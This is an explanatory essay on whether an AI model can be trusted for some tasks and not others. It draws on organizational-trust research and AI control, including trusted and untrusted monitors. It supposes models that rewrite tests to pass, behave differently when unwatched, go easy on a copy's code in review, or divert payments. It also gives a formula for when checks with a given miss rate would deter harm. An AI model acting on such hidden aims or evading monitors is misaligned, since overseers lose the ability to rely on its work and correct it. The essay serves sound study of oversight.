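# Trusting an AI Model for Some Tasks and Not Others

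## What it means to trust a model for a task

Task-specific trust is the willingness to depend on a person or system for one kind of task, regardless of whether one would depend on them for others. For example, a patient who lets a dentist drill a tooth would not let the same dentist draft a will. Organizational psychologists have written about this kind of trust for decades, mostly about trust in colleagues and managers. It has become a practical matter for artificial intelligence because companies now give a single AI model many kinds of work, in which mistakes range from harmless to ruinous. Whether anyone can sensibly trust a model for some of that work and distrust it for the rest depends on what trust is, and psychologists, security engineers and AI researchers use the word differently.

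### AI control and its monitors

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm an AI model can do in case it does not share its users' aims. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* justifies control on the grounds that nobody can currently guarantee that a highly capable model will act as people intend. The institute, a British government body, therefore researches both alignment and control. Alignment research tries to give a model the right aims. Control research looks for safety measures that would still work if alignment failed and the model deliberately tried to defeat them. The institute currently thinks control methods will stop scaling reliably once models are too capable for human auditors to cope with, so it does not expect control to be enough permanently.

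A monitor is a model that checks another model's work, and control researchers sort monitors into two kinds. A trusted monitor is one that its overseers judge unlikely to work against them, often because it is weaker than the model it checks. An untrusted monitor might work against its overseers, so they use it only with checks on the monitor itself. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes among its research priorities ways to watch "untrusted smarter systems" with a combination of humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems". The qualifier "relatively" is apt because, as the Institute also notes in naming a core gap, nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing. It adds that developers already use their internal models to automate safety evaluation and oversight. The label "trusted" is therefore someone's judgment, on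 good or poor grounds, about a property that nobody has confirmed.

Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports on seven rules that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out for running AI models inside companies. He advises companies to "trust the model the least" and to treat it as an insider risk, much as a security department treats an employee with wide access. The rules include an emergency brake, which a company would need only if it still gave the model work. Such a company depends on the model while trusting it as little as it can, and any account of trust has to allow for that.

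### One company, one model, four tasks

Suppose a maker of industrial pumps gives one model four tasks. The model translates the company's manuals. It writes routine code, such as scripts that rename files or fill in weekly reports. It changes the payment system, the software that pays staff and suppliers. It also acts as a monitor, reviewing code written by a copy of itself, which is another running instance of the same model.

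If a manual contains a clumsy sentence, the company has to apologize, and if a script is faulty, somebody loses an afternoon. One wrong account number in the payment system can send a month's wages to the wrong account before anybody checks. The review differs from the other three tasks because the model changes nothing there. A careless review does harm only if the other copy wrote something harmful, whether by accident or on purpose.

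A manager at the company, asked whether she trusts the model, would probably say that it depends. What it depends on takes some unpacking.

### Willingness to be vulnerable

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give a widely used definition of trust in organizations as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to the actions of another, the trustee. The trustor expects the trustee to do something specific that matters to the trustor, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee. Singh and Mayer apply the definition to AI in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* and narrow it slightly. They say that trust concerns "a particular task or purpose" and matters when the trustor cannot monitor or control the trustee.

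Being vulnerable means having something to lose. If an editor who reads both languages checks every line of the translated manuals before printing, the company has little to lose from the model's mistakes and can use the model with hardly any trust. If the editor goes on holiday and the manuals go straight to the printer, the company needs much more trust, even though the model hasn't changed.

The definition also ties trust to a particular action. Mayer and colleagues write that the question "Do you trust them?" must be answered with another, "trust them to do what?" They describe a specialist whom a firm trusts with analysis in his own technical field but not with making the first contact with an important customer. Philosophers describe trust in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes its general form, "A trusts B to do X", from Russell Hardin, and says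 that complete trust in a person is rare. On this view, it is normal for a company to trust its model with translation but not with payroll.

The specialist example only concerns ability, though. He lacks training with customers, but nobody suspects him of wishing the firm harm. Mayer and colleagues call trust specific to a domain when they discuss ability, which they distinguish from benevolence and integrity (roughly, a trustee's goodwill and its principles). AI control exists because a model's aims might be wrong, and it is much less obvious that bad aims are confined to one task as poor skills are.

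Trust in this account is a willingness, and the trustor takes on risk only by acting on it. Mayer and colleagues propose that the trustor compares its level of trust with the risk it perceives in the situation, where that risk excludes its beliefs about the particular trustee. It goes ahead if its trust is higher than the perceived risk and holds back if its trust is lower. This affects how one reads any company's rules about its model.

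The pump maker may trust the model equally to translate manuals and to handle payments, yet allow it only to translate because a payment error could lose more money. Different permissions are therefore poor evidence of different trust. A better test would compare tasks with similar stakes, such as handling payments and translating the safety instructions for a high-pressure valve, where an error could do as much damage as a misdirected payroll. If the company would let the model translate those instructions unchecked but still not let it handle payments, then its trust does vary with the task.

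A firm that monitors a subordinate closely has declined to take the risk, so Mayer and colleagues suggest that researchers who measure risk-taking count monitoring against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise suggests that, past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less that person trusts them. On this view, most of what AI control recommends is a substitute for trust. That substitute isn't available for the final checker, because nobody checks its work.

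### Trustworthiness, prediction and reliance

Trust belongs to the trustor, while trustworthiness, as philosophers use the word, is a property of the trustee. The two often don't match, as when people trust a swindler or turn away an honest stranger. Singh and Mayer instead use "trustworthiness" to mean the trustor's own evaluation of the trustee. The philosophers' usage is safer for a model that might deceive its users, because a model that succeeds in deceiving them gets a favorable evaluation it doesn't deserve. Trust also varies with the trustor. Mayer and colleagues' account includes a person's general propensity to trust, which is a fairly stable trait, so two managers at the pump maker could read the same file on the same model, learn the same things from it, and still disagree about whether to trust the model.

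People can easily mistake predicting a party's behavior for trusting it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger" when somebody brings bad news. An employee who knows this keeps bad news to himself, so being better able to predict the boss makes him less willing to be vulnerable. They also point out that a party may behave predictably because of strong controls around it, and that a person who is comfortable with the arrangement may be unwilling to continue once the controls are gone. Similarly, if a company knows that a model botches dates in every script it writes, its programmers can fix the dates and keep using the model without trusting it with dates.

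In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on knowing someone's character, from social trust, which rests on reliability and predictability among strangers. His example is an Uber ride. The passenger and driver don't know each other, but the app monitors both and both want good ratings, so each can be confident that the other will not cheat or attack. Social trust can scale to whole societies, and Schneier thinks it is the only kind people should place in AI. He calls AI systems "double agents" and argues that treating them as friends is a category error from which the companies that own them profit.

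Mayer and colleagues would call the Uber ride cooperation, which in their account can happen without trust when outside controls would punish a cheat, when nothing important is at stake, or when the other party's own motives happen to favor cooperating. The disagreement is partly about words, but it has practical consequences for the pump maker. Ratings and surveillance make a stranger reliable at the things they cover. A model that has translated well would face different controls and opportunities inside the payment system, so the company can use its translation record to predict whether it will behave well there only by making some assumption about why it was reliable.

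Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. To rely on something is to plan on its happening, which people can do even when they have doubts. Annette Baier proposed that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. Someone whose alarm clock fails to ring may be disappointed but hasn't been betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives a similar example from Katherine Hawley, of a shelf that gives way under a vase. People also rely on things because they have no choice, so, as Singh and Mayer observe, knowing that someone relies on something reveals little about why they do. For example, if the last programmer who understood the payment system has retired, the pump maker may rely on the model to make changes to it without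 trusting the model at all.

Perhaps a model, like the clock and the shelf, is something one can only rely on, not trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Jones holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which could include some machines. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to parties that the trustor perceives as acting with volition towards it, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain. Schneier denies that AI systems have agency and wants responsibility to rest with the people who build and run them. Singh and Mayer warn that talk of a machine's benevolence can hide the contribution of the organization around it, so they treat the AI and the organization together as the party to be judged.

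That last warning is fair, and an error in a pump manual may well be the fault of whoever supplied the glossary. But unlike the farmer's rain, a capable model could behave differently when someone checks its work than when nobody does. A company that has to plan for that possibility is dealing with a trustee in the sense that Mayer and colleagues intended, whether or not the model has anything like feelings about the company. The psychological vocabulary can therefore be useful even without a settled view on machine minds.

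### The trusted part of a system

Security engineers call a part of a system "trusted" if its failure can break the system's security policy, a short statement of what the system must protect. They call a part "trustworthy" if it will not fail. An intelligence officer who holds secret keys and sells them to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Calling a part trusted means only that the system's security depends on it, so a design with forty trusted parts has forty places where a failure could break its security policy.

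By this standard, whether the model is trusted for a task at the pump maker depends on whether anyone checks its work. It is not trusted with the manuals if the editor checks them. It is trusted with the payment system if its changes take effect without further checks, even if every manager thinks it is dangerous. It is also trusted to review code if nobody else reads the code it approves, because keeping harmful code from going live then depends on the model's judgment.

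The terms used in AI control can mislead here. The labels "trusted monitor" and "untrusted monitor" reflect someone's opinion of the model. But if the checks on an "untrusted monitor" are too weak to catch its failures, the company still depends on it completely, and a security engineer would list it among the trusted parts.

The manager's "it depends" could mean several things. She may think the model is good at languages but weak at accounting software. She may trust it equally on every task but see more at stake in the payroll. She may have checks on only some of the work, in which case she is comfortable with the manuals because she trusts the editor who checks them. Or she may suspect that the model would act against the company if it had a good enough opportunity, and believe that translation doesn't offer one. Can she justifiably give different answers to "do you trust it?" for the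 four tasks, and on what grounds?

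## Whether one party can be both trusted and distrusted

If the pump maker's manager doubted only the model's skills, she could easily justify four different answers, because nobody is equally good at everything. But she may also doubt its goodwill or its principles, and it isn't obvious that those doubts would apply to some tasks and not others. Organizational psychologists have a standard way to separate these grounds for trust, but they have long disputed whether a person can trust and distrust the same party at the same time. That dispute matters less to the manager than what her doubts are about.

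### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier researchers had named between one and ten characteristics that make people seem trustworthy, and Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three. Ability is the skills and competencies that give a party influence "within some specific domain". Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any gain of its own. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee follows principles the trustor finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle gave a similar list in the *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's credibility depends on intelligence, goodwill and character.

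Integrity requires more than consistency. Someone who pursues profit at all costs may follow that principle consistently, but a trustor who rejects the principle would not credit them with integrity. Likewise, if a model would do anything to make its code pass the company's tests, including rewriting the tests, the programmers could predict its behavior perfectly and still think it had no integrity.

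Mayer and colleagues use the example of a would-be mentor to show that a person can have some of the three characteristics without the others. A mentor who knows the profession and the company's politics can help a junior colleague, but may not do so. A mentor with a history of honorable dealings may know too little to be useful. Even a mentor with both skill and honor may have no particular attachment to the junior colleague. Confessing a mistake to that mentor would be rash, because the mentor might use the information to help the company at the junior's expense. A kind but inept mentor might tell the wrong people about the mistake and damage the junior's career.

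A lack of any one of the three characteristics can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues call them "separable", meaning each can vary independently of the others, but don't claim they are unrelated. Each is a matter of degree, and Mayer and colleagues don't specify how little of one a trustor will accept when the other two are high.

### Where the task comes in

The idea that trust is specific to a domain, which Mayer and colleagues credit to a 1972 paper by the management scholar Dale Zand, belongs to their discussion of ability, and their definitions explain why. A party has ability in a domain. It has benevolence towards somebody in particular, so a mentor can be devoted to one junior colleague and indifferent to the next. Its integrity depends on its principles and on who is judging them. If A is the trustor, B the trustee and X the task, their account of what trust depends on can be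 written as a formula:

*A's trust in B for X = f (B's ability at X, B's benevolence towards A, B's integrity as A judges it, A's propensity to trust)*

The task appears only once on the right-hand side of the formula. So if the manager's opinion of the model's benevolence and integrity stays fixed, under this formula she can trust it more with translation than with accounting software only if she thinks it is better at translation.

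The task could also affect how much each characteristic matters. Counting cash alone requires far more integrity than carrying a heavy box while its owner watches. Mayer and colleagues ask when each characteristic matters most, but they leave the question to later research.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) pooled 132 samples from studies of trust at work and found hints that trust is related to different qualities in different jobs. The correlation between trust and ability was .64 in manufacturing jobs and .41 in managerial jobs, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For integrity, it was .30 in manufacturing and .65 in management. Some of these figures come from only two or three studies, so Colquitt and colleagues draw no firm conclusions.

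If the pattern is real, someone could hold one fixed opinion of a colleague's integrity and still trust that colleague more for some tasks than for others. The manager could reason the same way about her model, but she would have to show that translation requires little integrity. Some translation seems to require a lot, such as translating the safety instructions for the high-pressure valve.

### Two dimensions

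In most of this literature, distrust is the low end of the trust scale. In *Trust and Distrust: New Relationships and Realities* (1998), Lewicki, McAllister and Bies proposed instead that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so one person can both trust and distrust another. They define trust as confident positive expectations about another's conduct and distrust as confident negative ones, so low trust is not the same as high distrust. People with low trust lack hope and hesitate, whereas people with high distrust are afraid and watchful.

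Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, describe the four combinations that result:

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Many good experiences and few bad ones; the parties take on more together | Confidence in some parts of the relationship and wariness in others; the trustor develops the first and limits access to the second |
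| **Low trust** | The parties know little about each other and expect nothing in particular | Many bad experiences and few good ones; the trustor avoids depending on the other party, or pays for controls |

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies took their example of high trust with high distrust from Paolo Mancini's field study of Italian politics. Journalists there cultivated politicians, whom they needed for information, but checked what the politicians told them before publishing it. The three researchers thought this combination might be the most common one in many-sided working relationships. In another example, from the 2006 review, one spouse trusts the other with the children but not with the sports car, after seeing how the other drives a stick shift.

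Lewicki and colleagues use a vegetable stand outside a farmhouse as their example of high trust with low distrust. The farmer leaves vegetables and a cash box on the stand and trusts customers to pay, but also locks the box, bolts it to the stand and never puts out much produce at once. They call the locks and bolts "appropriate measures of distrust", so it is a little odd that they classify the stand as low distrust.

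The stand can be explained without a second dimension. A farmer who trusted people equally with the carrots and the money box would still lock the box, because a dishonest customer might take a few carrots, but someone who stole the box would get a whole day's money. The thief may also be a passing stranger who never buys vegetables, in which case the farmer trusts one group and guards against another.

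### One scale, used for each task separately

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who had written the 1995 account of trust, replied to the two-dimensional theory in 2007. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014), in *Trust and Distrust: Polar Opposites, or Independent but Co-existing?*, quote their conclusion that "a complete lack of trust and distrust are the same thing". Schoorman and colleagues found no credible evidence for a separate concept of distrust. They did not deny that people have mixed relationships, but they thought that domain-specific trust already explained them, particularly through judgments of ability. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a co-worker whom one trusts to produce excellent research but would never put in front of senior executives, because the co-worker presents very badly. Schoorman and colleagues thought that one could not both trust and distrust somebody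 in general, or at least not for long.

Schoorman and colleagues also argue that a person who verifies another's work in a domain does not trust the other in that domain. This nearly follows from their definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. By that standard, the Italian journalists trusted politicians to talk to them but not to be accurate.

The one-scale view is hard to dispute for any single task. The manager can't be confident both that the model will pay the right account and that it won't, and the two-dimensional theory doesn't require her to be. In the 2006 review's formula, "A trusts B to do X and Y, yet distrusts B to do Z", trust and distrust apply to different actions. Both camps can therefore accept that the manager has a separate answer for each of the four tasks, and the example of the spouse with the sports car fits either view.

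Researchers still disagree about what a lack of trust means. *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) sorts the literature into three positions. Some researchers put trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale and treat the absence of trust as distrust. Others also use one scale but include a middle range where people neither trust nor distrust, which some of them call suspicion. The rest, including Lewicki, measure trust and distrust on two separate dimensions.

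The neutral range between trust and distrust is useful for understanding AI control. Overseers call a monitor untrusted when it might work against them, which is a much weaker claim than confidently expecting that it will. Suppose such a monitor reports that a piece of code is safe. An overseer who distrusted the monitor would have reason to ignore the report, or even to take it as a warning, while one who merely lacked trust in it could treat the report as weak evidence and look for more.

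Guo and colleagues connect the difference to two kinds of mistake. People who trust tend to miss real violations, and people who distrust tend to see violations that didn't happen. Someone who does neither can avoid the first mistake without becoming equally prone to the second. "Untrusted" is therefore a better word than "distrusted" for most monitors that AI control researchers have in mind.

### What the measurements support

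There is a fair amount of evidence that people have separate grounds for trust. Colquitt and colleagues found that ability, benevolence and integrity each had a correlation with trust of between .62 and .67. When the other two were held constant, ability had a standardized weight of .39, benevolence .26 and integrity .15, so each helped to predict trust beyond what the others predicted. They had expected something like this because ability concerns what a trustee can do, while benevolence and integrity concern what the trustee will choose to do.

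But the three characteristics were also correlated with one another, at .62 to .68. The correlation between ability and integrity was .66, so differences in how able people seemed accounted for about 44 percent of the differences in how principled they seemed. Colquitt and colleagues suspect that survey respondents find it difficult to tell the three apart, though able workers may really be more principled. They also note that many of the studies took all their ratings from the same person, which can inflate correlations. Somebody who admires a model's fluent translations may be inclined to think that it is honest too, and should discount that impression.

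People in the surveys rated a colleague or a boss as a whole. Typical statements were that the trustee was very capable of performing the job, or that sound principles seemed to guide the trustee's behavior. The results support separate grounds for trust, but they give no evidence on whether benevolence or integrity differs between tasks, because nobody rated them task by task. Colquitt and colleagues also did not include distrust in their analysis.

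Guo and colleagues collected the evidence that distrust is more than the absence of trust. In a brain-imaging study, Angelika Dimoka found that trust and distrust activated different areas of the brain. Ou and Sia created websites for imaginary online shops, including one that sold digital cameras. They predicted that photography tips would build customers' trust, but that customers wouldn't become suspicious of a shop without them. They also predicted that broken links on the payment pages would cause distrust, but that working links wouldn't build trust. The results supported both predictions.

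These findings suggest that trust and distrust have different causes. They don't show that anyone both trusted and distrusted a shop to deliver the same camera. Even Guo and colleagues, who favor studying trust and distrust separately, say there is limited evidence on how the two are related.

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 56 employees of two British local authorities that were going through a reorganization. Only one authority had avoided compulsory redundancies. The researchers asked employees how they felt about the changes, without mentioning their interest in trust. Employees sorted cards naming feelings, including "trusting" and "distrustful", by how strongly they felt each one, and then explained their choices in an interview.

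The cards gave little support to the idea that trust and distrust coexist, but the two could still be separate constructs, since employees in the interviews associated them with different expectations and behavior. The study was small and covered one kind of event, but it is a reasonable test of whether people both trust and distrust an employer in general, and the result favors Schoorman and colleagues. It does not test whether trust varies by task, because the employees were reacting to the reorganization as a whole.

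In *Trust Dynamics and Repair* (2017), an interview with fellow trust researcher Nicole Gillespie, Lewicki recalled that one reviewer of the 1998 paper thought its argument rested on "a house of cards", and that no data then existed to settle the matter. He also said that very few studies had since measured trust and distrust together. Gillespie mentioned a comparison of identical and fraternal twins by Reimann, Schilke and Cook, which suggested that the disposition to trust is partly heritable and that distrust owes more to shared upbringing. That is evidence about how trustors differ in temperament, but it has little bearing on whether one trustee can deserve both attitudes.

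### Reliability and values

Companies that don't trust somebody often respond with contracts and formal rules, but the rules often fail to restore trust. Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, explain this failure by distinguishing two dimensions of trust. One is task-specific reliability, roughly whether a party will do a given piece of work properly. The other is value congruence, or whether an employee's beliefs and values are compatible with the organization's. Sitkin and Roth argue that rules address worries about reliability but not about values.

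According to Guo and colleagues' account of the theory, a violation confined to one context or task damages trust there, and rules can repair it. When people think somebody has violated a fundamental value, their doubts spread across contexts and turn into distrust. More rules may then make matters worse, since they tend to make people feel more distant from one another.

Suppose one clerk at the pump maker keeps filing invoices late, and another thinks the company deserves to be robbed. A deadline and a checklist could restore the manager's trust in the first clerk. They might also prevent some thefts by the second, which can make such controls well worth having, but they would show him which transactions the company checks. The manager would be no more willing to leave him alone with the cash.

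This theory comes closest to the manager's question, because it links the kind of doubt to how far the doubt spreads. But it describes how people react, and people's reactions can be unfair. Sitkin and Roth illustrate it with how organizations responded to employees with HIV/AIDS. A diagnosis is no evidence of bad values, so anybody who distrusted a colleague because of one was prejudiced. Distrust can also lead to more distrust, a cycle that *Distrust in the Balance* describes in its case study of a reorganized court of law where judges and administrators had come to distrust each other. The spread of distrust from one task to the rest therefore doesn't prove that misconduct would spread too.

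### Trusting someone, and trusting someone to do something

Philosophers also disagree about whether trust is more basically a two-part or a three-part relation. Hardin's "A trusts B to do X" has three parts, which makes the task part of what trust is. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton hold that the two-part relation, "A trusts B", is more basic. On Hardin's view, somebody who says "I trust my sister" has left out what she trusts her sister to do. Domenicucci and Holton consider the sentence complete and hold that her trust helps explain why she expects particular things of her sister.

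Ordinary speech partly supports both views. If a woman says that she trusts her sister but wouldn't let her rewire the house, nobody will hear a contradiction. If she says that she trusts her sister but wouldn't leave her alone with a purse, people will wonder whether she trusts her sister at all. Hardin's form fits the wiring example well. The two-part form better explains why the purse example sounds strange, since that exception casts doubt on her trust in her sister as a person, which the wiring exception doesn't.

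Guo and colleagues report that, for Hardin, someone who is sure of a partner's intentions but doubts their competence merely lacks trust, while someone who is sure of the partner's competence but doubts their intentions distrusts them. They also cite research by Cho that doesn't quite fit this distinction. Cho found that competence did more to reduce distrust than to build trust, and that the reverse was true of benevolence. A customer may well come to distrust a shop whose payment page keeps failing, whatever the owner's intentions. So Hardin's distinction may be better as advice about which doubts should spread than as a description of which doubts do spread.

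Suppose the manager lets the model translate the manuals unchecked but suspects that it would steal through the payment system if it could. On the three-part view, she trusts it with one task and not the other, which is not unusual. On a strict two-part view, she doesn't trust the model at all and only relies on it for the manuals. Either description is fine, but the second is a useful reminder that she needs to explain why she expects a potential thief to translate honestly.

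### When the doubt is about values

It seems easy to justify trusting a party for some tasks and not others when the doubt is about its ability, but doing so seems to require further argument when the doubt is about its values. There are exceptions in both cases.

Some weaknesses affect a person's work in every field. An engineer who can't tell when she is out of her depth will be unreliable wherever the work gets hard, including in fields where she usually does well. Tasks can also require more kinds of skill than their names suggest. A translator with perfect German may mistranslate the instructions for a high-pressure valve if he doesn't understand what the valve does. So even when the doubt is about ability, it can be limited to one task only to the extent that other tasks require different skills.

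Conversely, some doubts about values are local. A judge may be scrupulous in general and still have to step aside when her brother is the defendant, because everyone can see which interest would tempt her and which case it affects. A bookkeeper who would never falsify an entry might gossip freely about salaries. An employer who knew both facts could give him the ledgers but not the personnel files, since his indiscretion happens to matter for only one of those tasks.

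A party's good conduct can also depend on whom it is dealing with. Mayer and colleagues describe a highly able manager who has shown little integrity with others but has grown attached to one employee and gives her resources even at other people's expense. They see a case for trusting this manager, who has shown the employee nothing but kindness, but they also see why she might wonder how long it will be before the manager betrays her as well. The manager's good conduct depends on the person rather than the task, and it will last only as long as the attachment does.

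In each of these cases, somebody knows enough about what the party wants, or which principles it keeps, to work out which tasks are at risk. That knowledge supplies the further argument, and without it the division by task is a guess. Suppose an employer catches a clerk stealing from the petty cash and doesn't know why he did it. If the clerk has debts, then anything he could sell is at risk, such as spare parts or a customer list. If he has a grudge, he might also delete files that nobody would buy. If he took the money for a sick child and would never do it again, perhaps nothing else is at risk. The employer can't decide which other tasks to take away from the clerk without some idea of why he stole.

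The pump maker's manager is in a similar position, except that she hasn't caught the model doing anything. If the model had a hidden aim, that aim would determine which of the four tasks gave it a useful opportunity. If the aim were to get money, the payment system would be much more useful than the manuals. If it were to win approval, the model might do careless work that looked good on any task where somebody rated the result, possibly including the translations. If it were to help its copies, the model might do everything else honestly but be too lenient when reviewing code.

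Each of these stories would justify dividing the work differently, and the manager has no particular reason to believe any of them. If she wants to keep using the model for some tasks, she needs either evidence about its aims or a reason to rely on it that holds whatever its aims are.

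## The different reasons for relying on a model

A bank may have several reasons to let a cashier handle its money. She counts accurately, and she doesn't know the code to the vault. As far as the bank can tell, she has no debts. A camera records what she does at the till. Her manager thinks she is honest. If the bank moved her to the loans desk, the camera would no longer help and her counting would matter less, but she would presumably still be honest.

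The pump maker's manager can look for the same five kinds of reason to rely on her model, and only some of them require her to know anything about the model's aims.

### Five grounds

| Ground | Evidence that supports it | Tasks it covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: the model does the task well | Its results on this task or very similar ones | Tasks that need the same skills | The work changes or gets harder |
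| Incapacity: it could not do the harm even if it tried | Determined efforts to make it do the harm, all of which fail | Tasks where the harm requires the missing skill | The developer improves the model, or somebody gives it better tools |
| No motive: the harm would gain it nothing on this task | Knowledge of what it wants and of what the task can affect | Tasks whose outcome makes no difference to its aims | Its aims change, or the outcome begins to matter to them |
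| Checks: somebody would catch or stop it | Tests of the checks, including their miss rate | Tasks that the checks cover | The checkers grow careless, or the model learns to do things they can't recognize |
| Good values: it would not want to do the harm | Its conduct when it could have gained by misbehaving, or direct evidence about its aims | Possibly all tasks | Retraining changes its values, or it meets a case where they give poor guidance |

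People usually use a tool because it does the job well, but ability only protects the company against mistakes. A model that has translated 500 manuals without an error is clearly good at translation, but if it ever had a reason to mistranslate a warning, the same skill would help it write a wrong sentence that read naturally.

A model that lacks the skill to cause a particular harm can't cause it deliberately, whatever its aims are. It may still cause other harms, including by accident. A toddler left alone with the family's tax papers can't falsify a return but can easily ruin one by spilling juice on it. If a model knows how to move money but has no password for the payment system, the company is relying on the password, which is a check, and not on the model's incapacity.

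A judge with no stake in a case is the standard example of someone with no motive. The parties don't need to know much about her character, because she gains nothing whichever side wins. Courts can check her shareholdings and family connections for evidence of a stake, but nobody has a comparable list of a model's interests. The manager can still compare tasks, because controlling a payment system would serve a great many aims, while mistranslating "tighten the bolt" would serve very few. This reason for relying on a model can disappear even if the model stays the same. For example, a model with no stake in its reviews might acquire one if the company asked it to review the software that would choose its replacement.

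Having no motive to do harm is also a weaker reason for trust than having a motive to do good. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) bases part of its case on Russell Hardin's stricter view that trust requires a belief that the other person's interests include one's own. A judge with no stake in a case may stop paying attention during the hearing, but a lawyer whose fee depends on winning probably won't.

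Checks may deter a party from trying something, or they may stop it from succeeding. Deterrence depends on what the party has to lose. Suppose a harmful act would be worth *G* to the model if it succeeded, and getting caught would cost it *C*. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the checker fails to flag. A model that simply weighed its chances would make the attempt whenever

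*m × G > (1 − m) × C*

If checks miss 10 percent of bad acts, the risk of being caught deters the model only when its loss from being caught, *C*, is more than a ninth of what it would gain by succeeding. A clerk who steals risks his job and perhaps prison. The company can threaten to withdraw or retrain the model, but the model loses something only if its aims give it a reason to avoid those outcomes. If *C* is zero, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Stopping the act doesn't depend on what the model has to lose. An accountant who reviews every payment before releasing it, and misses one bad payment in ten, still stops the other nine.

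Of the reasons for relying on a model, only good values could cover every task, including those the company hasn't thought of yet. Developers collect evidence that their models have good values. OpenAI, for example, reports that in a new suite of alignment evaluations, its GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Such results are some evidence of good values, but whether the values a model displays on one kind of task carry over to others is a separate question.

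For any of the five reasons, the evidence may not match the truth. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from philosophy between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches how trustworthy the other party is. Someone who reads favorable reports on a supplier may be justified in trusting it and still be wrong because somebody forged the reports. Another customer might trust a good supplier on a whim and happen to be right. The manager can only work on the justification, so she should know which of these reasons each piece of evidence supports. A perfect translation record, for example, is good evidence of ability but almost no evidence of incapacity.

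### Deterrence, knowledge and identification

Lewicki and colleagues describe a scheme that Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin proposed in 1992 for sorting the reasons for trust in business relationships. Deterrence-based trust exists when a party would lose more by breaking its word than it would gain. Knowledge-based trust comes from understanding a party well enough to predict what it will do. Identification-based trust arises when one party has taken on the other's preferences as its own, so that it can act on the other's behalf.

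Deterrence-based trust clearly corresponds to checks, at least those that work by deterring, and identification-based trust corresponds to good values. Knowledge-based trust is harder to place. What a company knows about its model might concern its skills, weaknesses or aims, so knowledge is better thought of as evidence for the other grounds than as a ground itself. The scheme leaves out incapacity and the lack of a motive, which is understandable because a business partner can usually cheat and usually has something to gain from it.

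Shapiro and her coauthors thought that firms could strengthen deterrence by dealing with each other repeatedly, dealing over many matters at once, and holding a partner's reputation "hostage", so that a firm that cheated would lose standing with everyone else in the trade. These methods are hard to apply to a model. A model's developer has a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to test its products carefully. But if the model had aims of its own, a threat to the developer's sales would deter the model only if it cared about those sales.

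Lewicki and Bunker later turned the three bases into stages. They renamed the first "calculus-based" trust because people count the benefits of a relationship as well as the penalties for cheating. Some relationships never get past that stage because they don't need to. A dry cleaner's customer, for example, wants clean shirts at a fair price, and neither side expects more. Others stop there because the law already limits what one party can do, as with a stockbroker. With longer acquaintance, many relationships come to be based on knowledge, and a few go on to identification.

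A company might naturally follow the same path with a model, checking everything at first and then checking less as it gets to know the model better. But Shapiro and her coauthors recommended keeping deterrence in place as knowledge grows, because the partner is learning too. After years of dealing with a firm, a supplier knows its ordering habits and which invoices nobody reads.

There is little evidence that the three types of trust are stages, each leading to the next. Lewicki and colleagues knew of no attempt to measure the types as Shapiro and her coauthors had defined them. When McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi tested the later version, they could not measure calculus-based trust as a single thing across different relationships, and they dropped it. They also followed relationships over time and found that trust does develop. The three types are still reasonable names for the reasons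 people have for trusting.

### Assurance and trust

The social psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi made a simpler distinction in 1994. They used "assurance" for the expectation of good treatment based on the other party's incentives, and "trust" for the expectation based on its character and goodwill. In their terms, checks that deter harm and the lack of a motive for it both provide assurance, and only good values provide trust. Being unable to do harm provides neither, since a party that can't do the harm needs no incentive to avoid it.

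Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* summarizes a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans had more trust in other people in general, while the Japanese placed more value on doing business through personal relationships. One explanation is that stable relationships between committed partners leave little uncertainty about how a deal will go, so people in them have less need for trust.

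Assurance extends only as far as the arrangement that supplies it. Ratings, for example, keep an Uber driver honest only on rated trips. Similarly, if a model always pays the right account while an accountant watches, the company has assurance only about watched payments. It would need another reason to rely on the model before it removed the accountant.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See wrote in 2004 about autopilots, navigation systems and factory controls. They wanted people to rely on these systems when they worked and not when they failed. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

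Lee and See described the basis for such trust by adapting ability, integrity and benevolence to machines. Ability becomes performance, or what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, or how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, or why designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended.

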